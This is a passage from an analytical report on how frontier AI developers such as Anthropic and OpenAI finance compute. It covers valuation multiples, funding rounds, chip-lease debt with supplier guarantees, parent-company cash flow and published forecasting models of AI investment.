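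Dividing by expected revenue gives a much less extreme picture. Fortune (2024) calculated that OpenAI's $157 billion valuation was 13 times the $11.6 billion it projected for the following year. The two ways of measuring are connected:

**multiple of current revenue = multiple of next year's revenue × expected growth**

OpenAI expected its revenue to reach 3.2 times the current rate, so a valuation of 13.5 times its expected revenue was 44 times its current revenue. Investors in Anthropic's September 2025 round valued the company at 37 times its run rate, but this was only about five times the $35.3 billion in revenue it made over the next four quarters.

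The same reasoning extends over several years. Suppose investors expect a company to be worth five times its revenue once its rapid growth ends, and want a return of 10% a year until then. Ignoring any cash the company pays out in the meantime, they would accept:

**multiple today = 5 × ((1 + growth rate) ÷ 1.10)^years of growth**

Three years of 50% annual growth would justify a multiple of 13, while three years of doubling would justify 30 and three years of tripling 101. A small change in expected growth can therefore have a larger effect on how much a company can raise than a year of actual sales does.

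### Counting growth twice

A forecaster who projects revenue several years ahead and then applies today's multiple counts the same growth twice, because today's multiple already reflects that growth. Suppose a company with $10 billion of revenue is valued at $300 billion, a multiple of 30, because investors expect revenue to double every year for three years. Revenue reaches $80 billion as expected and then stops growing, so the multiple falls to 5 and the valuation is $400 billion. Keeping the multiple at 30 would give $2.4 trillion. The forecaster would then expect a sale of 7% of the shares to raise $168 billion, but investors would pay $28 billion.

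In this example, the valuation rises by only 10% a year while revenue doubles. The valuation can rise faster only if investors become more optimistic about the next few years or about how long the growth will last.

Anthropic's revenue in 2026 far exceeded its own forecast. Between September 2025 and November 2026, its run rate grew 16-fold and its valuation eightfold, so each doubling of revenue raised the valuation by about 70%. Since the company sold about 7% of itself in each round, the money it raised also grew eightfold. A forecaster who knew Anthropic's future revenue exactly, but assumed it would again raise 2.6 years' worth of revenue as it did in September 2025, would have predicted a raise of $211 billion, twice the actual amount.

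The simplest correction is to lower the multiple as projected growth slows. The forecaster could also value the company in each later year at a multiple of the revenue investors will expect at that time, but this requires forecasting those expectations.

### Does spending follow what a company can raise?

The case for a valuation factor is strongest while customers are adopting a new technology quickly. Investors then pay for revenue that a company doesn't have yet, and the company spends what it can raise. Current revenue is only a starting point for estimating future revenue, so a high ratio of spending to current revenue doesn't show that the company must cut back. Spending adjusts once growth slows. If this argument is right, revenue growth, valuation multiples and the size of the market for AI products are better guides to spending than this year's revenue.

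In early 2025, a forecaster could have applied the argument to OpenAI. The company expected about $12 billion of revenue that year and had raised money for a data center campus costing about $30 billion, or 2.5 times as much. If revenue tripled every year, it would grow about fivefold in 18 months, to $60 billion, by which time the chip generation after next would have arrived. At the same ratio, OpenAI could then raise money for a campus costing $150 billion. A training run of three or four months there would use chip time worth only about a tenth of that amount.

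The estimate was close to what happened. OpenAI secured commitments of $122 billion in March 2026 and was seeking another $30 billion by October. However, $35 billion of the $122 billion was conditional, and the money has to pay for staff and other expenses as well as data centers.

One success doesn't show that investors will always increase their funding in step with revenue. They could refuse after a disappointing model, even if existing products were still selling well, or they could run out of money. In the years up to 2025, the total Anthropic had raised since its founding grew about 3.5-fold a year. After the listing, that total was about $247 billion. Another four years of the same growth would take it to $37 trillion, more than half the value of the US stock market in 2025. The growth of outside capital has to slow long before then, and revenue has to make up the difference for compute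 spending to keep growing at the same rate.

A similar problem appears when a forecaster assumes the same multiple and dilution at much higher revenue. At 20 times revenue, a company with sales of $1 trillion would be worth $20 trillion. To sell 7% of itself, it would have to raise $1.4 trillion from investors, 13 times what Anthropic raised in its record-breaking listing.

These limits haven't yet stopped the leading companies, which have moved on to larger sources of money as they exhausted smaller ones. US venture capital funds managed about $1.2 trillion in 2025, so they couldn't have supported this growth for long. Technology companies and government investment funds provided much of the money in later rounds. The stock market has added index funds, which buy shares almost automatically, but a company can go public only once. The Korea Times cites an estimate that index funds will buy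 up to 30% of the shares in Anthropic's offering by the end of 2026.

### Anthropic's unspent cash

Even when investors are willing to fund a company, it might not spend the money. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Among companies that aren't banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.

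Three months later, Anthropic had moved some of the cash into investments, but the two together still totaled $131.9 billion. That is 93% of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding, by the figures in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. The company hadn't needed to spend its investors' money, even with that quarter's much higher compute bill.

From 2023 to September 2026, Anthropic had about $38 billion in revenue and spent about $29 billion on compute, so customers have in effect covered the cost. Investors paid for most of the compute until 2025, but revenue has since grown so much that those early deficits are small by comparison.

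The valuation factor would therefore have given a poor forecast for Anthropic in 2026. The February and May rounds brought in $95 billion, or 1.9 times the roughly $50 billion of revenue the company will probably earn that year. A forecaster who knew this, and assumed that Anthropic would spend the new money over two years and put 55% of both it and revenue into compute, would have predicted compute spending of $54 billion, or 1.07 times revenue. Anthropic is on course to spend about $29 billion, or 0.57 times revenue, which puts its actual valuation factor close to 1, compared with about 2.6 for OpenAI.

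Part of the reason is that Anthropic couldn't have spent the money quickly. It orders most of its capacity so far ahead that money it raised in May 2026 could buy little extra computing that year, except at high short-term prices. A company also has good reason to sell shares when investors are enthusiastic, even if it has no immediate use for the money. Cash protects it if it has ordered more compute than its revenue can pay for. Cash also helps reassure suppliers who sign long contracts with the company, as the next section explains.

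Some of the money may still be spent on compute. After the listing, Anthropic had about $237 billion, and roughly $70 billion of contract payments were due by September 2027. It could keep paying at that rate for more than three years without using any of its revenue. A forecaster including this reserve should spread it over several years, starting only when the contracted capacity arrives.

### Rounds that happen once

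A funding round is a one-time source of money, unlike revenue. If OpenAI's investors add $28 billion a year to its compute budget, that part of the budget disappears when the money runs out, unless the company raises more. To maintain the same compute budget without new funding, OpenAI would need about 2.6 times as much revenue, assuming it still spent half of its revenue on compute.

The companies have raised money so often that it resembles a regular income. Anthropic raised the five rounds in the table within 20 months. Its three rounds in 2026 brought in about $200 billion and reduced earlier shareholders' stake by about 20%. Five years at that pace would leave those shareholders with about a third of their original stake. They may accept this while the company's value is rising quickly, since a smaller part of a much larger company is worth more. If the valuation stopped rising, further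 rounds would reduce their stake without that gain.

A forecaster can account for repeated rounds by adding up the money a company raises in a year and setting "years" to 1. This works only if the company keeps raising similar amounts relative to its revenue. In the table, Anthropic's rounds have fallen from at least 2.3 years' revenue each to 1.3, even though they have grown much larger in dollars.

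### Can selling access to AI models justify the valuations?

The valuation factor depends on investors' confidence, so it matters whether the companies could plausibly earn enough to justify their valuations. Peterson worked backwards from OpenAI's $852 billion and Anthropic's $965 billion valuations to find the revenue each company would need in ten years. The calculation adds up the cash a company produces each year after all its costs, including new data centers and model training, and discounts later cash because investors want a return. It treats cash flow after the tenth year as a single lump sum.

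In the main case, investors want a return of 15% a year. Cash flow rises steadily from −10% of revenue to 25% over the decade, and then revenue and cash flow grow by 2% a year. On these assumptions, a company in its tenth year is worth about twice its revenue.

| Assumptions | OpenAI's required revenue in year ten | Anthropic's required revenue in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
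| Investors want 10% instead of 15% | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| Cash flow reaches 40% of revenue instead of 25% | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| Both of these changes | $347 billion | $386 billion |
| Main case, with cash after year ten worth half as much | $2.17 trillion | $2.39 trillion |

The main case requires revenue to grow by an average of 49% a year at OpenAI and 41% at Anthropic for ten years. With both favorable changes, the required growth falls to 31% and 23%. Anthropic's higher valuation in November hasn't raised its required growth rate much, because its revenue has risen too. Scaled up to a $1.5 trillion valuation, Peterson's main case requires revenue of about $2.3 trillion, or growth of about 40% a year from Anthropic's October run rate.

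Peterson then asks whether selling access to AI models could bring in this much. Access includes subscriptions, employee seats and usage fees, but not advertising or a share in other companies' products. In February 2026, OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users. With 200 million subscribers and 100 million business users, it would take in $52.8 billion a year from them at the prices Peterson assumes. Usage fees would have to supply the remaining $295 billion in the most favorable case, or $1.27 trillion in the main case.

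In the main case, OpenAI and Anthropic would together need $2.79 trillion in revenue in 2036. If people and businesses worldwide spent $5 trillion on AI software and services that year, the two companies would need 56% of it. In the favorable case, they would need 15%. The $5 trillion is a round number for illustration, and if the market were only $2 trillion, the main case would be impossible.

Other sources of income could help, but Peterson found little evidence of their size. OpenAI's advertising trial reached annualized revenue of $100 million within six weeks, and the company has proposed taking payments tied to the results of scientific work. Both companies are also moving into services that help businesses install AI. The consulting firm Accenture produces about $10.9 billion of cash a year, so a service business of that size would supply only about 3% of the cash that either valuation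 requires in the main case.

Peterson concludes that selling access could justify the valuations, but only on demanding assumptions, and doesn't try to judge whether investors are right. The paper values the whole company at the price of its latest shares, which can overstate its value because those shares may carry protections that older ones lack. The Anthropic calculation also starts from a date before the company published full accounts.

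Peterson finds that doubling a company's starting revenue, with everything else unchanged, lowers the revenue it needs in year ten by only 2% to 3%. About three quarters of the company's value comes from cash that arrives after year ten. Today's sales therefore add almost nothing to the valuation directly and matter mainly as evidence of what the company will earn much later. Revenue can stop predicting valuation if investors learn something else about the future.

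In the autumn of 2026, some of Anthropic's investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after it showed them financial details, according to CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Revenue was still growing. At the listing's 7% dilution, the lower valuation meant raising about $35 billion less, which is more than Anthropic will probably spend on compute in all of 2026.

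## How do debt, supplier guarantees and parent companies add to the budget?

An AI company can rent chips that someone else bought with borrowed money. Lenders have to believe that the AI company will keep paying rent for years. When the AI company is young, a richer company often promises to cover part of the loss if the rent stops.

### Leasing $34.5 billion of chips

In November 2025, when its run-rate revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced it would invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's case study found nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program, all of it owed by other companies.

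The largest part paid for TPUs, AI chips that Google developed with Broadcom. Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of them for five years. AI XPV Platform, a company set up for the deal, used that agreement to borrow $34.5 billion from investors led by funds of the investment firm Apollo. It buys the racks of chips, leases them to Anthropic and repays the lenders from the rent. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the equipment they could seize.

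AI XPV Platform is a special-purpose company, which means that it exists for one transaction. It holds only the lease, the racks and the debt. Lenders therefore know exactly what they have a claim on, and Broadcom can put a limit on what it promises them. The debt has three layers:

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
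| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The sale money goes to the lenders, and Broadcom then pays the A1 and A2 lenders whatever they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

Lenders accepted 2.75 percentage points less interest on A2 than on B. On $24 billion, that saves $660 million a year at first. But A2 lenders are repaid earlier as well as getting Broadcom's guarantee, so Epoch AI treats 2.75 points as the most the guarantee could be worth to them.

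The gap doesn't show that Anthropic could have financed all its chips at 8.5% without Broadcom, because the B lenders supplied only 13% of the money. Borrowing another $30 billion from lenders willing to take the same risk might have required a much higher rate, or might have been impossible.

If the rent repays the whole debt in equal payments over five years, at an average interest rate of about 6%, it would be $8.2 billion a year. That is nearly as much as Anthropic's run-rate revenue when it announced the program, and about 12% of its annualized revenue by the third quarter of 2026.

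### Borrowing for the buildings

Separate project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers for the chips at five sites. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the data centers and supply them to Anthropic.

| Site | Developer | Power for computing | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
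| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

At Lake Mariner, where Fluidstack has signed a ten-year lease, Google plays a role similar to Broadcom's. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or end the lease by making a payment toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

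The Lake Mariner debt still pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than Broadcom's guaranteed A2 layer. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are worried about construction delays and the limits of Google's guarantee, which takes effect only when each lease begins. Google guarantees all of the Lake Mariner debt, so there is no unguaranteed layer to compare it with.

### Is money the limit on compute?

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Lenders supplied more than five times Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $9 billion at the time of the announcement, and much of the money was in place before revenue jumped in 2026. This comparison slightly overstates the risk the lenders took, because the run rate had already reached $14 billion by February.

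An October 2026 deal nearly twice the size of the first supports the conclusion. Three banks and Blackstone agreed to finance another $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. About $43.5 billion, or 69%, is senior debt, which is repaid first, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Broadcom does not guarantee the junior debt. Unguaranteed debt therefore rose from 13% of the first deal to about 30% of this one.

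Lenders wanted higher returns for the risk, though. Blackstone's funds took $9 billion of the junior debt at a yield above 10%, according to Observer's *Why Blackstone’s President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026), compared with 8.5% in the earlier deal. Part of that increase may reflect the general rise in borrowing costs. ServerNews' *Broadcom договорилась с банками о кредитах на $63 млрд* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent almost two months persuading the banks. Some grew uneasy in the final weeks but stayed in after getting higher interest rates and further assurances about the guarantee. The banks plan to sell the debt to other investors in 2027, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*, so they could lose money if interest rates rise before then.

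The October guarantee works differently from the earlier one. If Anthropic defaults and the racks sell for less than 72.5% of what it still owes on the lease, Broadcom pays the difference. For example, if Anthropic owes $100, Broadcom pays $12.50 if the racks sell for $60 and nothing if they sell for $80.

The strength of this protection depends on the resale value of the chips. A company that borrows the full price of its racks at 6% and repays it in equal installments over five years still owes 63% of the price after two years. If the racks lose 28% of their value each year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, they are then worth 52% of the price, or 82% of the debt. If Anthropic defaulted then, the junior lenders would take the loss and Broadcom would owe nothing. Broadcom would have to pay only if the chips had lost value unusually fast, which could easily happen in a slump that made Anthropic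 default.

Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, argues that lenders underrate the chance of finding a second customer for used chips. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA sees more risk in TPUs than in Nvidia's chips because fewer companies can use TPUs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Both could be right, since Gray is talking about AI chips in general. If TPUs are riskier, lending against Nvidia chips may expand more easily. In November, investor demand allowed Apollo and Goldman Sachs to increase a financing of Nvidia chips for SpaceX to about $44 billion, Observer reports.

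Guarantors could reach the limit of their own credit before lenders run out of money. Broadcom's two guarantees could reach $29 billion and about $43 billion. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of equipment by the end of 2028. At about $34.5 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost $690 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share as in the first two deals, its guarantees would total $470 billion to $580 billion, four to five times the $115 billion it expects to earn from AI chips in its 2027 financial year. Its exposure would fall as customers paid their rent, so it would never owe the whole amount at once, but the ratings agency Moody's has warned that Broadcom's risk would increase if it made several such deals in quick succession.

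Epoch AI's conclusion therefore holds for the deals Anthropic has made so far. It is less informative about whether several AI companies could each borrow hundreds of billions of dollars in the same few years with guarantees from the same few suppliers.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Leases like these are part of a much larger total. Anthropic's filing of 10 November 2026 put its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, up from $895.4 billion a week earlier, Observer reports. The main contracts, with amounts from Tom's Hardware and an updated Google figure from Hindustan Times, are:

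| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, some from 2026 | No, except after a default |
| Google | about $121 billion | Until July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | Until April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
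| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or doesn't deliver |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | $34.9 billion depends on Lambda securing a site |

These seven come to about $644 billion. The rest of the total probably comes from deals that the prospectus mentions without describing. The total doesn't include another $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on Google's chips, or more than $20 billion on AMD's, because those agreements have no fixed dollar amount.

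About three quarters of the $644 billion is firm, leaving out the SpaceX contract and the conditional part of Lambda's. Reuters found a similar share in an earlier draft of the prospectus, in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion. About 80% of that was non-cancelable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. If Anthropic uses less of Google's cloud than it promised, it must pay Google the difference.

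Of the $900.9 billion, about $70.7 billion is due by September 2027. If Anthropic pays each of the seven contracts evenly over its term, roughly $450 billion, or half the total, is due before 2031. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. With even payments, Anthropic would pay an average of roughly $110 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, nearly three times its annualized compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. This estimate is rough, and would be much lower if Anthropic canceled the SpaceX contract.

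A commitment becomes an expense only as the capacity arrives, so a forecaster shouldn't count it as spending in the year the company signs it. Counting the full $900.9 billion in 2026 would give a compute-to-revenue ratio of about 18, when the actual ratio will probably be 0.57. The forecast would then count the same chips again in later years, as Anthropic paid for them.

Adding the special-purpose companies' debts to the commitments also counts the same chips twice. The $63 billion deal didn't change Anthropic's rent, only who would own equipment that Anthropic had already agreed to lease. The earlier $34.5 billion deal is probably also included in the $161.2 billion of Broadcom rent. For a spending forecast, the useful number is the amount due each year, which is a minimum for contracts that let Anthropic buy more.

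### When a supplier funds its customer

Under an agreement from March 2026, Broadcom can also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through convertible notes, which Anthropic may use only for rent on Broadcom's equipment. That would cover about a third of the $125.2 billion due under one five-year lease, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. The notes normally pay 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes at 85% of the market price, so $1 billion of notes would convert into $1.18 billion of shares.

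AI suppliers commonly give customers money that comes back as sales, which critics call circular financing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, seven chip or computing suppliers bought $26.0 billion of shares in a private sale, according to Anthropic (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports that Amazon owned 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% after the listing.

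In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that such deals inflate valuations. A cloud company buys shares at a price it helps to set, and later investors use that price as their starting point. The AI company spends the money on the cloud company's services, and its growing costs seem to justify an even higher valuation in the next round. Unlike an ordinary investor, the cloud company has no reason to push for less spending on computing, because it sells the computing. Grogan's main example is Amazon, which invested $8 billion in Anthropic and by February 2026 valued its stake at $60.6 billion, using internal models.

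A supplier might overpay for a customer's shares because the customer can spend the money on the supplier's chips. Suppose the supplier buys $10 billion of shares, and the customer spends it all on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The supplier has spent only $4 billion overall, so it comes out ahead even if the shares are worth $5 billion. This works only if it couldn't have sold the chips to anyone else. If another customer would have paid $10 billion in cash for them, the shares effectively cost the supplier $10 billion, and it has no reason to overpay.

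Circular financing should therefore inflate valuations most when chips are plentiful and suppliers need customers. Chips were scarce in 2026, which weakens Grogan's argument for that year.

One argument for treating these deals as ordinary vendor credit is that suppliers offer them to compete with each other. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson argues that Broadcom has to offer such support because Nvidia does the same for some of its large customers. Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers have also long helped customers pay for their products.

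The amounts also suggest that supplier money can't cover most of Anthropic's compute bills. Rao (2026), in *Bei Anthropic wird nach dem Börsengang abgerechnet*, puts Amazon's total investment commitment at about $18 billion, against at least $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend on Amazon's cloud. Google invested $20 billion in 2026. Even if Anthropic spent all of this money with the company that invested it, it would cover only about a sixth of its contract with each company. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.8 times its compute spending, though some of that revenue came from the same suppliers.

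The stock market listing further tested the valuation, because suppliers and other investors paid the same $83 a share. Suppliers bought 22% of the $119.5 billion of shares sold, a total that includes the extra shares the banks had an option to buy. The price rose to about $111 on the first day. Suppliers alone are therefore unlikely to have set the valuation, though it could still be wrong.

Supplier finance can make the financial system riskier even when the price is fair. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School points out that a guarantee protects one lender while concentrating risk elsewhere. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble is now more likely to spread. Some private lenders have become more selective about AI deals, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion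 exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

A forecast needs to treat supplier money separately from other outside money. A company can spend cash from ordinary investors on salaries or save it, but Broadcom's notes can pay only for compute, so their compute share is 100%. The notes add to the budget only if Anthropic uses them, and Anthropic has little need to borrow at 9% because it has a large reserve of unspent cash.

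### Developers inside larger companies

Training budgets depend least on AI revenue at Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceX's AI unit, because their parent companies can pay for training with money from other businesses. Meta, for example, gets most of its income from advertising. It expected capital expenditure of $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026).

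Suppose a parent company's businesses produce $150 billion of cash a year, and it spends $30 billion of this on developing AI models. If its AI products bring in $5 billion, its development spending is six times its AI revenue. If that revenue doubles, the ratio falls to three, but the parent may have no reason to change the budget. Its total cash flow and willingness to invest are better guides to the budget than its AI revenue.

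Cash is becoming a constraint for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, often called hyperscalers because they run enormous data centers. Epoch AI compares their combined capital expenditure and operating cash flow, the cash a business produces before investment. Capital expenditure was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year.

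At those rates, capital expenditure as a share of cash flow rises by 38% a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23). If the share reached 100% in the third quarter of 2026, it would have been 72% a year earlier and would be 138% a year later. At 138%, the companies would have to fund 28% of their capital expenditure from sources other than that year's operating cash flow.

Amazon was close to that point by March 2026. Its operations had produced $148.5 billion in cash over the previous twelve months, 30% more than a year before, but only $1.2 billion was left after capital expenditure, according to The Next Web (2026). Oracle was already spending more than its operations brought in.

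A parent company can go past 100% by using savings, borrowing or selling shares. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares in 2026. The hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales were on course to exceed $305 billion for the year, more than double the 2025 amount, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The companies can also lease data centers, which keeps the cost out of the capital expenditure that Epoch AI counts. Growth that relies on these sources depends more on investors' confidence than growth paid for by advertising or cloud sales.

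Most hyperscaler capital expenditure isn't a training budget. It includes data centers for cloud customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. When Amazon buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, the purchase counts as Amazon's capital expenditure and the rent as Anthropic's compute spending. A forecaster who adds the two counts the chips twice.

A parent company also chooses between renting chips out and giving them to its own researchers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could put their own needs first. The choice is especially direct for SpaceX, because every Nvidia chip it rents to Anthropic raises its AI revenue but is unavailable for training its own models. If either company ends the contract in 2027, SpaceX's AI revenue could fall as its training capacity rises.

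## How do published forecasts set the investment share?

Most published forecasts of AI training base spending on the size of the economy, the supply of chips, a company's own plans, or the returns that investment should earn, rather than on AI companies' revenue. A few models include revenue, but only one of those discussed here has an explicit valuation factor, and changing that factor wouldn't change how much computing power the model predicts.

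### Spending limited by the size of the economy

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated when AI might transform the economy. Cotra's biological anchors model estimates the compute needed to train such an AI by comparison with human brains and evolution, then estimates when someone would be willing to pay for that much compute. According to Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Cotra's best guess is that spending on the largest training run doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, then grows by 3% a year.

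The slowdown to 3% comes at about $200 billion. The cost of a training run would take about 19 years to grow from $1 billion to that level at Cotra's pace, but six years at the 2.4-fold annual growth that Cottier and colleagues measured for 2016 to 2023.

Davidson kept the idea of a limit but let spending speed up before reaching it. The calculation has two parts:

**spending on the largest training run = world spending on AI compute × share of that compute used for the run**

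Both parts start growing faster at a point Davidson calls "wake up", when governments, investors and large companies realize how valuable AI could be. In the model, this happens when AI could readily do 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. Workers worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year, so those tasks are worth about $3 trillion a year.

After wake-up, world spending grows at a continuous rate of 22% a year and the largest run's share at 75%, so spending on the largest run increases about 2.6-fold each year. Once the share reaches its limit, spending on the run grows about 25% a year until the run costs about 1% of world output. Open Philanthropy's summary of the report describes the share as growing threefold a year, but the 72% rate it gives would only double the share each year.

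Davidson based the 22% on how quickly industries have expanded in the past. For example, semiconductor revenue grew at rates of 6% to 18%, and wartime munitions production at 20% to 45%. Davidson calls such estimates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

According to a footnote in the summary, the extra money could come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue or from outside investors attracted by impressive demonstrations. Davidson didn't model either source in detail, so a single growth rate represents both reinvested revenue and the valuation factor.

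AI investment has since grown faster than Davidson expected. AI capital expenditure was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the largest cloud companies were increasing theirs by about 70% a year. Part of the difference is that Davidson was really forecasting the number of chips, and deliberately ignored how strong demand would raise chip prices.

The spending rule had a modest effect on Davidson's timeline. The model's median date for AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's. Faster growth in training's share of world output accounted for about two of those years, and AI automating research and other work for about six.

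### Spending that depends on AI's returns

Hyperbolic growth models give AI's earnings a direct role. Let *x* be the yearly output of AI systems and *f* the resources that people devote to improving them, both as shares of world output. At first, only human investment improves AI:

**yearly increase in *x* = *r* × *f*^(1 + *B*)**

Once AI can replace human workers, its own output adds to the investment:

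**yearly increase in *x* = *r* × (*x* + *f*)^(1 + *B*)**

The constant *r* sets the speed of growth, and *B* determines how strongly growth accelerates. Long-run economic history suggests a *B* of about 0.5, which means that doubling *f* increases the yearly gain 2.8-fold. A forecaster in 2022 could have estimated *r* at about 3, based on about $100 billion of investment in AI, revenue growth from $50 billion to $60 billion, and world output of about $100 trillion.

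In the second equation, all of AI's output goes back into improving AI, a reinvestment share of 100%. Output then becomes infinite in about eight months if AI starts with resources equal to world output, and in just over two years if it starts with a tenth of that. The model includes AI revenue but has no investors or valuations. It also leaves out the cost of serving customers, which real companies have to pay before they can reinvest. The revenue figures cover AI software of all kinds, so they are a poor guide to frontier developers.

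In *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, spending depends on future returns instead of current ones. An imaginary planner divides up the world's output each year:

**consumption + AI chips + hardware research + software research + other investment ≤ world output**

The planner maximizes the value of consumption over all future years, discounting later consumption. It buys more chips as long as the future consumption they make possible is worth more than the consumption given up today. Neither company revenue nor valuation appears in the equations. Epoch AI uses current spending only to set the model's starting point, choosing the share of tasks already automated so that the model reproduces the actual ratio of compute spending to world output.

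The planner can't buy unlimited chips at today's prices, because expanding production quickly is expensive. If new chips add a fraction *u* to the existing stock of compute in a year, the average price rises according to this formula:

**price paid ÷ ordinary price = ((1 + *au*)^*χ* − 1) ÷ (*χau*)**

Epoch AI uses values above 2 for *χ*. The example here sets *χ* to 3 and *a* to one year for illustration. With these values, adding half the existing stock costs 1.6 times the ordinary price per chip, adding an amount equal to the stock costs 2.3 times, and adding twice the stock costs 4.3 times.

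Even with such costs, the best level of AI investment for 2025 in GATE's simulations is $25 trillion, according to Epoch AI. That is about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. Epoch AI thinks the world may be investing far too little. It accepts that the model omits some obstacles, but warns that adding more of them to lower the estimate could amount to choosing the answer in advance.

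The $25 trillion isn't a good forecast of what companies will spend, because the planner counts the benefits to everyone, while a company's investors count only the profits they expect to receive. The planner can also use the whole world's output to pay for the investment.

Two optional settings make the planner more cautious. One lowers the value it assigns to research, since other companies can copy a discovery. If this "R&D wedge" is 2, the planner treats $2 of research as having the effect of $1. The wedge doesn't apply to buying chips, so it covers only part of the difference between public benefits and private profits.

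In the other setting, the planner is unsure how far automation will go. The planner considers several paths that look identical at first, but on some AI stops improving before it can do every task. Each time AI passes one of these stopping points, the planner rules out that path. Doubt about the later stages generally reduces investment today. In a real market, the same doubt would lower the valuations of AI companies.

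### Starting from the supply of chips

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes very rapid AI progress. Its supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), starts from chip production rather than finance. It projects that production will grow 1.65-fold a year, limited by the supply of advanced packaging and memory, and that better designs will make chips 1.35 times as powerful each year. Together these would increase the world's stock of AI compute about 2.25-fold a year.

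Dean also assumed that the leading AI company's share of that stock would grow about 1.5-fold a year, from roughly 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. The company's compute would therefore grow 3.4-fold a year. Because each dollar would buy about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, the company's spending would have to grow only 2.4-fold a year.

Dean projected revenue separately, by extending OpenAI's growth with a gradual slowdown. The ratios in this table are therefore a result of the forecast and not an assumption:

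| Year | Forecast revenue | Forecast compute cost | Forecast ratio | OpenAI's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4 billion | $6 billion | 1.5 | about 2 |
| 2025 | $14 billion | $16 billion | 1.1 | about 1.3 |
| 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion | 0.9 | 1.4–1.5 |
| 2027 | $140 billion | $100 billion | 0.7 | – |

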